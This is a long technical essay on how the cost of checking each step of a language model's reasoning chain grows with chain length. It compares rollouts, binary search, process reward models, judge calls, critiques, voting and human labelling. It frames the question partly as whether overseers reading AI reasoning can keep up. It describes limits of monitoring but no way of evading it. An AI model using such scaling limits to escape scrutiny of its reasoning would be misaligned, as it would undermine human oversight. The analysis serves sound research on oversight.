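# How the cost of checking each reasoning step grows with the length of the chain

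## What is counted: steps, verifier calls, tokens and the price of a chain

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before answering a hard question, a current model usually writes out its working, called a chain of reasoning, or chain for short. Some chains reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and others make a mistake in one line and carry it to the end. To catch such faults, researchers split the chain into steps and have people or other models judge each one. This takes money, time and computing power. The question is how that cost grows as chains get longer, and whether it grows faster than the cost of writing the chain.

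Anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning should care more about how fast the work of checking grows than about how much work it takes at any one length. If checking takes ten times as much work as generating at every length, an overseer can plan for it. But if doubling a chain doubles the work of generating it and quadruples the work of checking it, an overseer who inspects every step will fall behind at some length, however little work the checks took at first. Human checkers may face a further problem. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that people run into a limit of "cognitive scalability", because verifying the steps of a hard problem gets difficult faster than producing the answer does. They give no measurements to support this.

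### A short solution with a wrong step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, show a labelling screen with a school algebra problem on it. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The answer is 14. Here is a solution along the same lines, with a slip added in line 5:

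1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.
7. The numerator is 7.

Line 5 should read 6x − 14. Lines 6 and 7 follow correctly from the incorrect line 5. If T is the number of steps and ℓ is the number of tokens in each, the length of the chain is L = Tℓ. Here T is 7 and ℓ is roughly 15, so L is about 105 tokens.

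If a solution has an error in line 5 and ends with 7 instead of 14, a grader using outcome supervision compares the final answer with the answer key and marks the whole solution wrong. Under process supervision, the grader judges each step, so the feedback also locates the error. Developers train reward models on either kind of feedback. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. They differ partly in granularity. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM so broadly that an ORM is a PRM with a single step.

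Lightman and colleagues had labellers check each solution only up to its first wrong step. The algebra solution then needs five labels instead of seven, and nobody has to decide whether a valid inference from a false line counts as correct. The researchers also chose this method because it keeps the human effort close to that of an outcome label when there is no easy answer key, since a labeller must already find a mistake to decide that a solution is wrong.

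### Where the verdicts come from

People are the oldest source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that was still technically valid.

Step labels can also come from rollouts instead of a person. A rollout is a continuation that a model writes from a partial chain through to a final answer. Researchers sample k rollouts from the end of a step, and the share that reach the known answer is the step's Monte Carlo label. Most rollouts from the end of line 4 should reach 14, but few from the end of line 5 should, unless the model corrects the error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the underlying quantity as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far. This differs from the correctness of the latest step, because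 a strong model can recover from a wrong line and a weak one can fail after a correct one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a coarser rule that many pipelines use, where a step passes if at least one of a fixed number of attempts reaches a correct answer. These pipelines usually discard everything after the first step that fails.

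The remaining source is a model that judges the text directly, and its design greatly affects how much computation the check takes. A scoring PRM gives a number at the end of each step, and Lightman and colleagues need only one forward pass (one run of the text through the model) to get every score in a solution. A generative verifier writes its own reasoning about the solution or step before giving a verdict. V and colleagues regard scoring PRMs as lightweight but narrow in domain, and generative verifiers as better suited to complex checks. A person can also read the critique that a generative verifier writes.

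### Four counts

"Cost" can mean at least four things, and studies report different ones:

- *Labels* are verdicts on steps.
- *Verifier calls* are requests to a person or model for a verdict. With rollouts, each sampled continuation is one call.
- *Tokens generated* are tokens that a model writes in order to produce the verdicts.
- *Tokens read* are tokens that the checker takes in.

The table gives these figures for the algebra solution. They are based on critiques of 200 tokens and eight rollouts from each of the first six lines, with each rollout as long as the rest of the original solution. The last line needs no rollouts because it already states the answer, which can be compared with the key. The figures leave out the problem statement and assume that nothing carries over from one call to the next.

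| Source of verdicts | Labels | Verifier calls | Tokens generated | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, stopping at the first error | 5 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| PRM, one pass | 7 | 1 | 0 | 105 |
| Generative verifier, one critique per line | 7 | 7 | 1,400 | 420 |
| Rollouts, eight per line | 7 | 48 | 2,520 | 2,520 |

Three of the four methods produce the same seven labels, but the number of generated tokens ranges from zero to 24 times the length of the solution. The values in the columns also grow at different rates as T increases, so a method can be linear in T in one column and quadratic in another.

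### Why writing costs more than reading

*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) describes two phases of running a model. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces output tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before, and the processor spends most of its time fetching the model's weights and stored state from memory.

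How much more energy or time an output token takes than an input token depends heavily on the set-up. On an A100 data-centre processor with optimised serving software, Ruf and Detyniecki measured about 850 times as much energy per output token as per input token at a context of 1,000 tokens, and about 750 times at 112,000. With ordinary software the factor was roughly 150 to 230, mostly because each input token took more energy. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, timed a Mistral model through its commercial interface and fitted 6.71 milliseconds per output token and 0.018 per input token, a factor of about 370 before any effect of context length. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found a factor of only 11 to 39 on a consumer graphics card, for five models that handle images as well as text.

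The largest of these figures overstate what a busy provider pays, because Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time, whereas commercial servers decode many sequences together. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that the sequences in a batch share each fetch of the weights, so the cost per sequence falls as the batch grows. List prices show a much smaller gap. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for both GPT-6.2 Astra ($40 and $8 per million, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list) and Claude Opus 5.5 ($20 and $4, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page).

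### Long contexts

The price per token also depends on how much text comes before it. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, has more to do as the text grows. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the arithmetic of prefill. For an input of S tokens, and leaving out a small fixed term, the work per token in each layer is proportional to

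4d² + 2df + Sd,

where d is the width of the model and f the width of its inner layers. Only the last term contains S. Multiply by S tokens and the total has a linear part and a quadratic part, which are equal when S = 4d + 2f. For a model with d = 4,096 and f four times as large, that happens at about 49,000 tokens.

Measurements also show the time and energy per input token starting to rise in this region. Ruf and Detyniecki found that energy per input token stayed flat up to about 32,000 tokens on the optimised software. In Krupp and colleagues' fit of processing time, the quadratic term overtakes the linear term at about 67,000 tokens, and at 200,000 the average input token takes four times as long as it would in a short prompt.

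Generating each token also takes more work as the context grows. The model stores a state for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, and rereads all of it for each new token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts this at 36 gigabytes of memory traffic per generated token for Mistral Large 2 at a context of 100,000 tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that fetching the weights dominates until the context reaches a length that depends on the hardware, after which the cache dominates. In Krupp and colleagues' fit, an output token after 200,000 tokens of input takes about 37% longer than one after a very short input.

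A buyer's bill is linear in tokens until the prompt passes a pricing threshold, even where the computation is not. Anthropic bills most of its recent models at one rate per token up to a million tokens, but input for Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

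### Prefix caching

A verifier that checks a chain step by step rereads the earlier lines at each step. To judge line 5, it needs lines 1 to 4 as context, which it has just processed to judge line 4. Prefix caching avoids this repetition by storing the model's internal state for text it has already read. The seven critiques in the table require 420 tokens of reading in total, but only 105 are new, and the other 315 can come from the cache. Caching saves even more on rollouts, because all eight continuations from a line share one prefix.

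Providers still charge for cached tokens, but at a discount. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million for them on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 5% of the normal input price and 1% of the output price. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the input price, depending on the model. It also charges for storing the text, at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour. A constant discount lowers the cost of rereading but doesn't change how the number of reread tokens grows. Each new token the verifier writes also has to attend to the whole prefix, even if the prefix is cached.

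### The verification-to-generation ratio

The verification-to-generation ratio is the resources used to check a chain divided by those used to generate it, measured in the same unit. For the algebra solution, the ratio in generated tokens is 0 for the PRM, about 13 for the critiques and 24 for the rollouts. In money, using GPT-6.2 Astra's prices for both generator and verifier and no caching, the ratios are 0.2, 14 and 29.

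The ratio at a given L is easy to change. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token on the same price list, so using it as the verifier would cut the critiques' ratio from 14 to 3.5, assuming that it judged as well and wrote no more. Critiques of 200 tokens are also very long for lines of 15. How the ratio changes as L grows matters more, because a cheaper verifier can't keep the ratio low if it keeps rising.

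### Costs paid once and costs paid for every chain

Training a PRM has an upfront cost because it requires labelled data. Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, a set of human step labels, to train a PRM that could then score new solutions with no person involved. If the labels and training cost D, and the PRM scores N chains at a cost of c each, checking costs D/N + c per chain. With enough chains, D adds little to the cost per chain, which then depends mainly on how c grows with chain length.

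Still, D depends on length too. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues report that solutions in two common test sets, ProcessBench and PRMBench, average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling every step takes several times the work of labelling outcomes. D may also recur. They warn that a PRM that scores well on a fixed test set can fail on the unfamiliar chains a model produces during search, and they recommend continually retraining the PRM on the current generator's errors. Chains much longer than those in the training data would plausibly cause the same trouble.

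Rollouts are done mostly during training, because they need a known answer and a new question usually comes without one. Human checking, by contrast, must be repeated in full for each new chain.

### What counts as a step

Every count that involves T depends on how the chain is split into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line. *PDCR* (2026) describes newlines and sentence endings as the most common rule, and lists explicit markers such as "Step 1:" among the alternatives. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) split the chain according to the model's confidence in its next word, because they argue that fixed rules miss the real decision points. They report that their PRM cost over 30% less to build than existing open-source ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups tokens into pieces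 of roughly fixed size, with a cap on the number of pieces.

None of these rules is clearly the right one. Zheng and colleagues write that the field has no principled way to tell where one thought ends and the next begins. They note that in program code, judging every line breaks up the syntax, while judging each function as a whole loses much of the detail that step checking was meant to provide.

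The rule for dividing a chain into steps can determine how much checking appears to grow with the chain's length. A chain of 4,000 tokens has 100 steps if each step is 40 tokens long, but 16 steps of 250 tokens if a study always cuts chains into 16 pieces. If the chain grows to 40,000 tokens, the fixed-size rule gives 1,000 steps, so at one verdict per step the number of labels rises tenfold. Under the other rule there are still 16 labels, so by that count checking doesn't appear to grow. But each piece is now 2,500 tokens long, with room for many separate errors, and the person or model judging it has to read ten times as much for each verdict.

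## What the arithmetic predicts for each method

If every step has the same length, the number of steps is proportional to the length of the chain, and the cost of each checking method follows from fairly simple arithmetic. The examples use steps of ℓ = 40 tokens and chains of T = 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, or 400, 4,000 and 40,000 tokens. They leave out the problem statement and the checker's instructions, and they assume that a checker token costs the same as a generator token. The results are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

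### Rollouts from every step

To label step t, a model starts from the end of that step and writes the rest of the solution k times. If each rollout is as long as the part of the chain that it replaces, it runs to T − t steps, or ℓ(T − t) tokens. The last step needs no rollouts, which leaves k(T − 1) calls, or roughly kT, and the tokens generated add up to

kℓ[(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] = kℓT(T − 1)/2.

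Dividing the verification tokens by the chain's Tℓ tokens gives a verification-to-generation ratio of k(T − 1)/2, which does not depend on ℓ. With eight rollouts per step, the ratio is 36 for 10 steps, 396 for 100 and 3,996 for 1,000. Calls grow linearly with T, but tokens grow quadratically because a longer chain has more steps to start rollouts from and each rollout is longer on average.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, a chain of 10 steps costs 1.6 cents to write and 58 cents to label, while a chain of 1,000 steps costs $1.60 to write and about $6,400 to label. Reading the prefixes adds a fifth to the labelling bill without caching and about 1% with it.

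Attention raises the ratio a little further. Every rollout runs to the end of the chain, but only rollouts from early steps pass through its beginning, so the average rollout token is about two-thirds of the way along, compared with halfway for the average token of the original chain. When contexts are so long that attention dominates the compute per token, the ratio is about a third higher than k(T − 1)/2.

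A labeller could work forward from step 1 and stop at the first step from which every rollout fails. If that is step e, this takes kℓe(T − (e + 1)/2) tokens. When the first error tends to come at around step 5 however long the chain is, the total is linear in T. But when it tends to come halfway through, stopping there still takes three-quarters as many tokens as labelling every step, and the total is still quadratic. A constant chance of error at each step leads to the linear case. As Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, the position of the first error then follows a geometric distribution. Its average hardly changes once chains are long.

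### Binary search for the first error

If a chain's final answer is wrong and the aim is only to find the first error, most of these rollouts are unnecessary. The labelling method OmegaPRM uses binary search instead (Luo, Liu and colleagues, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, 2024). It runs k rollouts from the midpoint of the chain. If at least one reaches the known correct answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. Each test halves the part that remains, so the search takes about k·log₂(T) calls instead of kT. With k = 8 and 1,000 steps, that is about 80 calls instead of 8,000.

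The number of tokens saved depends on where the error is, because rollouts from earlier steps are longer. Take a chain of eight steps. If the error is in step 8, the tests come after steps 4, 6 and 7, and one rollout from each generates 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 steps in total. If the error is in step 1, the tests come after steps 4, 2 and 1, and one rollout from each generates 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 steps. On longer chains, the total is close to kL for an error near the end and kL(log₂(T) − 1) for an error near the start. With k = 8 and T = 1,000, the search generates between 8 and 72 times the length of the chain. If the error is equally likely to be at any step, the average is 40 times the length, and each tenfold increase in T raises that multiple by only about 13.

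The search has to run its tests one after another, because each result determines where the next test goes. With enough hardware, rollouts from every step can run at once, but a search through 1,000 steps still takes about ten rounds.

The search also relies on every test giving the right result. Luo and colleagues say they assume "no false positives or negatives". A model that recovers from a wrong line can reach the right answer from a prefix that contains an error, and the search then looks too late in the chain. If all k rollouts from a correct prefix happen to fail, the search looks too early. In either case, it never returns to the half it discarded.

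Noise need not destroy the logarithmic growth. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, study searches through K ordered items in which each comparison comes out wrong with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. A search that chooses each comparison in the light of earlier results can succeed with probability 1 − δ after a number of comparisons on the order of

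log(K/δ)/(1 − H(p)),

where H(p) is the entropy of a single error in bits. Dividing by 1 − H(p) multiplies the cost by about 1.9 when 10% of comparisons are wrong, and by 34 when 40% are. If someone has to choose all the comparisons in advance, the number becomes linear in K. Rollouts don't fit the model very well, though, because their chance of a false result varies with the position of the test and can be far above one half.

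### Reading the chain once

A scoring PRM reads all L tokens in one call and generates none, so its token count grows linearly with L, but its arithmetic also includes the quadratic attention term. For the example model, whose linear and quadratic parts are equal at about 49,000 tokens, attention adds 0.8% to the arithmetic of reading 400 tokens, 8% at 4,000 and 81% at 40,000. The generator's attention arithmetic grows in the same way as it writes the chain. A PRM of the same size therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as the generator at any length, but does it more efficiently because it processes the tokens in parallel.

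This usually requires a model trained to output a score at the end of each step. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result from ordinary chat models with no extra training. As such a model processes a text, it computes an internal state at every position that summarises everything up to that point. But the model gives a verdict only after the closing part of a prompt that asks for one, so Yao and colleagues append one copy of that closing part for each prefix they want to check. They restrict attention so that each copy has access to the draft only up to the end of its prefix, and to none of the other copies.

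Checking n prefixes, each with a closing part of u tokens, takes a single pass of L + nu tokens, whereas checking each prefix separately would take n passes. With one boundary per step, the total is L(1 + u/ℓ), which is still linear in L. If u is 10 and ℓ is 40, the pass has 25% more tokens than the chain, regardless of the chain's length.

The verdicts come without any written reasoning, which may make them less accurate. Yao and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge whole draft answers. When they took whichever verdict the model found more likely, "correct" or "incorrect", they caught only 60–70% of the errors. They caught nearly all of them when they accepted a draft only if the model gave "correct" a probability of at least 99.7%, and they report that this rejected few good drafts. The drafts were ordinary answers with brief explanations, not long chains.

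### One judge call per step

A judge can also take one step at a time. Ye and colleagues did this with 150 solutions from the PRM800K test set, which had 1,152 steps between them. For each step they gave the judge the question and the solution up to that point. If the judge reads the whole prefix every time, a chain takes T calls, and the tokens read add up to

ℓ(1 + 2 + … + T) = ℓT(T + 1)/2.

The judge reads 2,200 tokens for a chain of 10 steps, 202,000 for 100 and about 20 million for 1,000, or 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5 times the length of the chain. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that the total grows this way for any process of n steps that resends its full history at each step.

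With prefix caching, each call has to process only the newest step, and the newly processed tokens add up to L. The cached tokens still cost money, though. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, with one-word verdicts, reading costs the following multiples of what it costs to generate the chain:

| Steps | No caching | All earlier steps cached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 100.1 | 5.2 |

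Caching cuts the cost of checking a 1,000-step chain by a factor of 19. The cost still has a quadratic part, which is larger than the linear part once the chain passes about 40 steps.

Zhao and colleagues measured a similar effect when GPT-6 Astra solved chains of 16 linked maths problems, one call per problem. Resending the whole history took 11 times as many input tokens as sending only what the next problem needed. With prefix caching, the model had to process 3.05 times as many tokens when the whole history was resent. The model was solving problems instead of checking them, but the input grows in the same way.

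A model also can't use another model's cache, so a judge that isn't the generator has to process the whole chain at least once. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on coding agents, includes this difference in its cost formula. When the agent samples extra candidate actions at a step, their input costs a fraction α of the normal price because it is already cached, but the verifier's input gets no such discount.

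In practice, agents can reread a great deal of text at each step. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents at work, found that the median step of a Claude agent read back 126,000 tokens of earlier context and added 857. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 116,000 and 886. A judge that received the full context at every step would read well over a hundred old tokens for each new one.

Sending the judge only the lines that a step depends on would avoid the quadratic term. To check line 5 of the algebra solution, for example, the judge needs only line 4. Zhao and colleagues prove that if each step depends on a bounded number of earlier ones, and each call receives only those, the total input grows linearly with n. In their maths chains the dependencies were obvious, because each problem used the answer to the one before. Free-form reasoning doesn't come with a list of what each line depends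 on, so identifying the dependencies takes extra work. A judge that sees only the listed premises also can't detect a contradiction with any other line.

### Written critiques

If the judge writes a critique of v tokens for each step, it generates vT tokens in total, which is v/ℓ times as many as the chain contains. With 200-token critiques and 40-token steps, the judge generates five times as many tokens as the chain, however long the chain is. Attention takes more compute per token as the context grows, but this doesn't change the ratio of compute much, because the critique of a step follows almost the same context as the step itself. If a long context adds 30% to the compute for each critique token, it adds about the same percentage for each step token.

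Repeating the critiques raises the ratio but doesn't change how it grows with chain length. Ye and colleagues sampled 11 written judgements per step, one for the verdict and ten to estimate the judge's uncertainty. With the lengths assumed here, the ratio would be 55.

The ratio grows with the length of the chain if later critiques are longer, as they might be if the judge restates earlier results or traces a claim back to where it first appeared. Suppose the critique of step k has 200 + k tokens. The ratio is then 5.1 for 10 steps, 6.3 for 100 and 17.5 for 1,000. The extra k tokens add little to the total at 10 steps, but they make up most of the critique tokens at 1,000.

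Cutting every chain into 16 pieces, whatever its length, has the opposite effect. With critiques of 200 tokens, the ratio is 3,200/L, which falls from 8 at 400 tokens to 0.08 at 40,000. It falls only because each critique has to cover more text as the chain grows.

### Holding the error rate of the whole chain fixed

In these formulas, each step gets one verdict, however long the chain is. But a checker that is good enough for ten steps may be almost useless for a thousand. For N steps that each fail independently with probability ε, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance that all of them succeed as (1 − ε)^N, and the same formula applies to verdicts. A checker that is wrong 1% of the time gets every verdict right on about 90% of 10-step chains, 37% of 100-step chains, and one in 23,000 chains of 1,000 steps.

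To keep the chance of any wrong verdict at δ, the error rate of each verdict has to fall to about δ/T. One way to do this is to take the majority of several independent votes on each step. The majority's error rate falls exponentially with the number of votes, so the votes per step need to grow only as log(T/δ), and the total as T log T. If a single vote is right 90% of the time and δ is 5%, each step needs 7 votes in a 10-step chain, 11 in a 100-step chain and 15 in a 1,000-step chain. If each vote is a 200-token critique, the ratio of checking to generation rises from 35 to 55 to 75.

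Flexible voting needs fewer votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one option leads every other by a set margin. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right option wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m),

where m is the margin. For the same three chains, margins of 3, 4 and 5 are enough, and the average number of votes per step is about 3.7, 5.0 and 6.2. The growth is still T log T. Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. With a margin of 3, a small model made every move correctly. They were voting on the moves themselves, not on verdicts about them, but the arithmetic is the same.

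Zhao and colleagues show that the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a family of tasks in which the agent gets no feedback and can't revise earlier steps. On these tasks, any method that relies on repeated sampling needs on the order of n log n calls.

Finding out only whether a chain contains any error can take fewer checks. Zhu and colleagues prove that it takes on the order of K log K noisy checks for K items if the checker has to choose all the checks in advance. If the checker can choose each check based on earlier results, the number is only linear in K, because most of the repeated checks can go to the few steps that look suspicious.

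All of this depends on the votes making independent errors. Suppose one step in 1,000 contains something the judge misreads the same way every time. A chain of 1,000 steps then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such step, and further votes cost money without lowering that figure. Zhao and colleagues use perfectly correlated votes as a counterexample to the claim that repetition always helps. In their experiments, GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied widely along a chain, so a single average described the results poorly. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, mainly because this reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

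The cost can also rise faster than T log T if the checker rejects correct steps and the generator has to rewrite them. Zhao and colleagues analyse a rule under which the generator rewrites a step until every one of several checks accepts it. As an example, assume the generator gets 5% of steps wrong, and each check accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 20% of correct ones. To keep the chance of any wrong step in the finished chain below 5%, the rule requires 2 checks per attempt for 10 steps, 4 for 100 and 6 for 1,000. The generator then writes each step an average of 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 times, respectively. For long chains, the total number of generator calls grows as T^1.16 at these error rates, and the exponent is higher for checkers that reject more correct steps.

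### How many rollouts a long chain needs

The formulas for rollouts also hold k fixed, and on a long chain eight rollouts may be far too few. A correct prefix leads to the right answer with some probability q. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the number of successes among k rollouts then follows a binomial distribution. The share of successes therefore has variance q(1 − q)/k. When q is 0.1 and k is 8, the standard deviation is 0.106, slightly more than q itself.

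The chance that all k rollouts fail is (1 − q)^k. In this example, a labeller who passes a step only if at least one rollout succeeds would mark this correct step as wrong 43% of the time.

The value of q also depends on how much of the chain is left to write. Suppose that each remaining step succeeds with probability 0.99 and that any mistake ruins the answer. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of rollouts has to be:

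| Steps remaining | Chance that one rollout succeeds | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2 |
| 100 | 37% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 69,000 |

Once success is rare, the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps. Each rollout from the start of a 1,000-step chain is about 40,000 tokens long, so labelling the first step alone would take about 2.8 billion tokens, which would cost about $110,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price.

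Binary search has the same problem. With 500 steps remaining, a rollout from a correct prefix succeeds 0.66% of the time, so all eight fail in 95% of cases. If the error is in the second half of a 1,000-step chain, the first test will nearly always send the search to the first half instead. A 95% chance of avoiding this would take about 450 rollouts at the midpoint, so the early tests would use most of the rollouts.

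This case is pessimistic because it assumes that any mistake ruins the answer. Current reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, so the success rate depends on how often they make a mistake and never correct it. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step. A rollout of 1,000 steps then succeeds 37% of the time, and seven rollouts are enough instead of 69,000. A rollout may also find a shorter route to the answer than the original chain took.

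But such a model will also often reach the right answer after a wrong step, so the wrong step passes the check. The models that make rollouts practical on long chains therefore produce the rollouts that are least informative about whether a particular step is correct.

The arithmetic predicts that labels will be least reliable for early steps, because these have the most reasoning left after them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that rollout labels are less accurate for early steps and attributes this to the steps' greater uncertainty. Improving these labels also takes the most compute, because their rollouts are the longest.

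### The formulas side by side

The table uses k = 8, ℓ = 40 and v = 200, and all of its figures are derived, not measured. Each ratio is a method's token count divided by the L tokens of the chain. The token count is of tokens generated for methods that write rollouts or critiques, and of tokens read for methods that return only scores or one-word verdicts. Except in the caching row, no call reuses work from an earlier one. The voting row uses the majorities calculated above, with m = 7, 11 and 15 votes per step.

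| Method | Calls | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Ratio counts | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from every step | k(T − 1) | kℓT(T − 1)/2 | kℓT(T − 1)/2 | generated | 36 | 396 | 3,996 |
| Binary search for the first error | about k·log₂(T) | kL (late error) to kL(log₂(T) − 1) (early error) | kL(log₂(T) − 1) (late error) to kL (early error) | generated | 7–19 | 8–45 | 8–72 |
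| PRM, one pass | 1 | 0 | L | read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-word verdict per step, whole prefix resent | T | about T | ℓT(T + 1)/2 | read | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |
| One-word verdict per step, prefix cached | T | about T | L new, ℓT(T − 1)/2 cached | newly read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Written critique per step | T | vT | ℓT(T + 1)/2 | generated | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Written critiques with majority voting | mT | mvT | mℓT(T + 1)/2 | generated | 35 | 55 | 75 |

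## Human step labels: what the labelling records show

A person who judges every step of a T-step chain gives T labels, but we have no formula for how long each label takes or whether step 100 takes longer to judge than step 10. The best evidence comes from researchers who had people label model-written solutions and published an account of the work. They usually report how many labels they collected and when a labeller could stop, but few report the hours spent, and most of their solutions are short.

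### PRM800K

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. They discarded about a quarter of the labels: those used for quality control and those on steps where the labeller couldn't complete the task. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The average was about 10.7 labels per solution both before and after filtering.

The problems came from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and a model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them towards one method. Under the written instructions, a step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Counting neutral steps as positive rather than negative changed the PRM's result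 on the test problems by less than one percentage point.

Before the main phase, every labeller judged 30 solutions that the researchers had already marked, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. In each later round, the researchers used 10 to 20 problems as further checks and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

The first phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final set. Labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of the alternatives repeated each other, and labellers spent a lot of time on lengthy, uninteresting solutions, some of which got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. For the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling stopped at the first negative step.

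In one record from the second phase, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Line 3 of the solution factorises 200,000 incorrectly. The labeller spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on the task and gave seven labels, three for the first three lines and four for alternatives to line 3. Nobody judged the rest of the solution. The average of 10.7 labels per solution includes labels for alternatives like these, so labellers judged fewer than 10.7 lines of the average solution.

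### Choosing which solutions to label

The second phase had ten rounds. In each, the generator wrote several solutions per problem, the current PRM ranked them, and labellers received mostly the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each, so a human label is likely to be useful for training it. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in a correct answer, compared with 85% in the first.

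Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient, but they simulated the labelling, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then chose a sample, of which 80% were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. The large PRM labelled the sample, and the researchers compared how fast new reward models improved when trained on selected and on unselected data.

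The model trained on the largest selected set did slightly worse than the trend predicted. When the researchers retrained the small PRM between rounds, as they had done with the real PRM, training became unstable and the results were no better. They couldn't afford to repeat the human labelling without selection, so nobody knows how much selection saved in the human labelling.

A 2.6-fold saving doesn't change how the number of labels grows with chain length. If labels are proportional to steps, the same number of labels covers chains 2.6 times as long. The saving also replaces some human work with computation, since a model has to write and score many solutions that nobody will label. Selecting solutions by their PRM score may also favour short ones. The score is the product of a solution's step probabilities, which the researchers say slightly penalises solutions with many steps.

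*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead selects solutions by uncertainty. The PRM has several output heads that each make a prediction, and the disagreement among them measures its uncertainty. The researchers label only the solutions on which the PRM is uncertain. A reasoning model does the labelling, so the method saves computation rather than people's time.

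These methods help researchers build a training set, because they can choose the most useful solutions. But an overseer who needs to know whether a particular chain is sound has to check that chain.

### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues argue that labelling the first error in a solution takes people about as much work as labelling its outcome. This holds only where there is no easy answer key. MATH has one, so its outcome labels needed no human work, and the step labels were extra work. The researchers expected the argument to matter more in complex domains without answer keys.

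They also wanted to compare the two kinds of supervision fairly. Process supervision already has the advantage of locating the first mistake, and labels beyond it would have increased that advantage.

How much labelling this rule saves depends on how often the generator makes mistakes. Suppose each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The labeller reaches step t only if the t − 1 steps before it were all correct, which has probability (1 − p)^(t − 1). Adding these probabilities for all T steps gives the expected number of labels:

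1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.

However long the chain is, this never exceeds 1/p.

| Chance of error per step | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 95.2 | 632 |

With a 5% error rate, a chain of 1,000 steps needs hardly more labels than a chain of 100, because nearly every long chain contains an early mistake and labelling stops there. A chain with no mistakes still needs a label for every step, and correct chains are the ones people want to use. At this error rate, 60% of 10-step chains are correct throughout, but only 0.6% of 100-step chains are. An overseer who samples and checks chains until one passes would need about 13 labels on average for 10-step chains and about 3,400 for 100-step chains.

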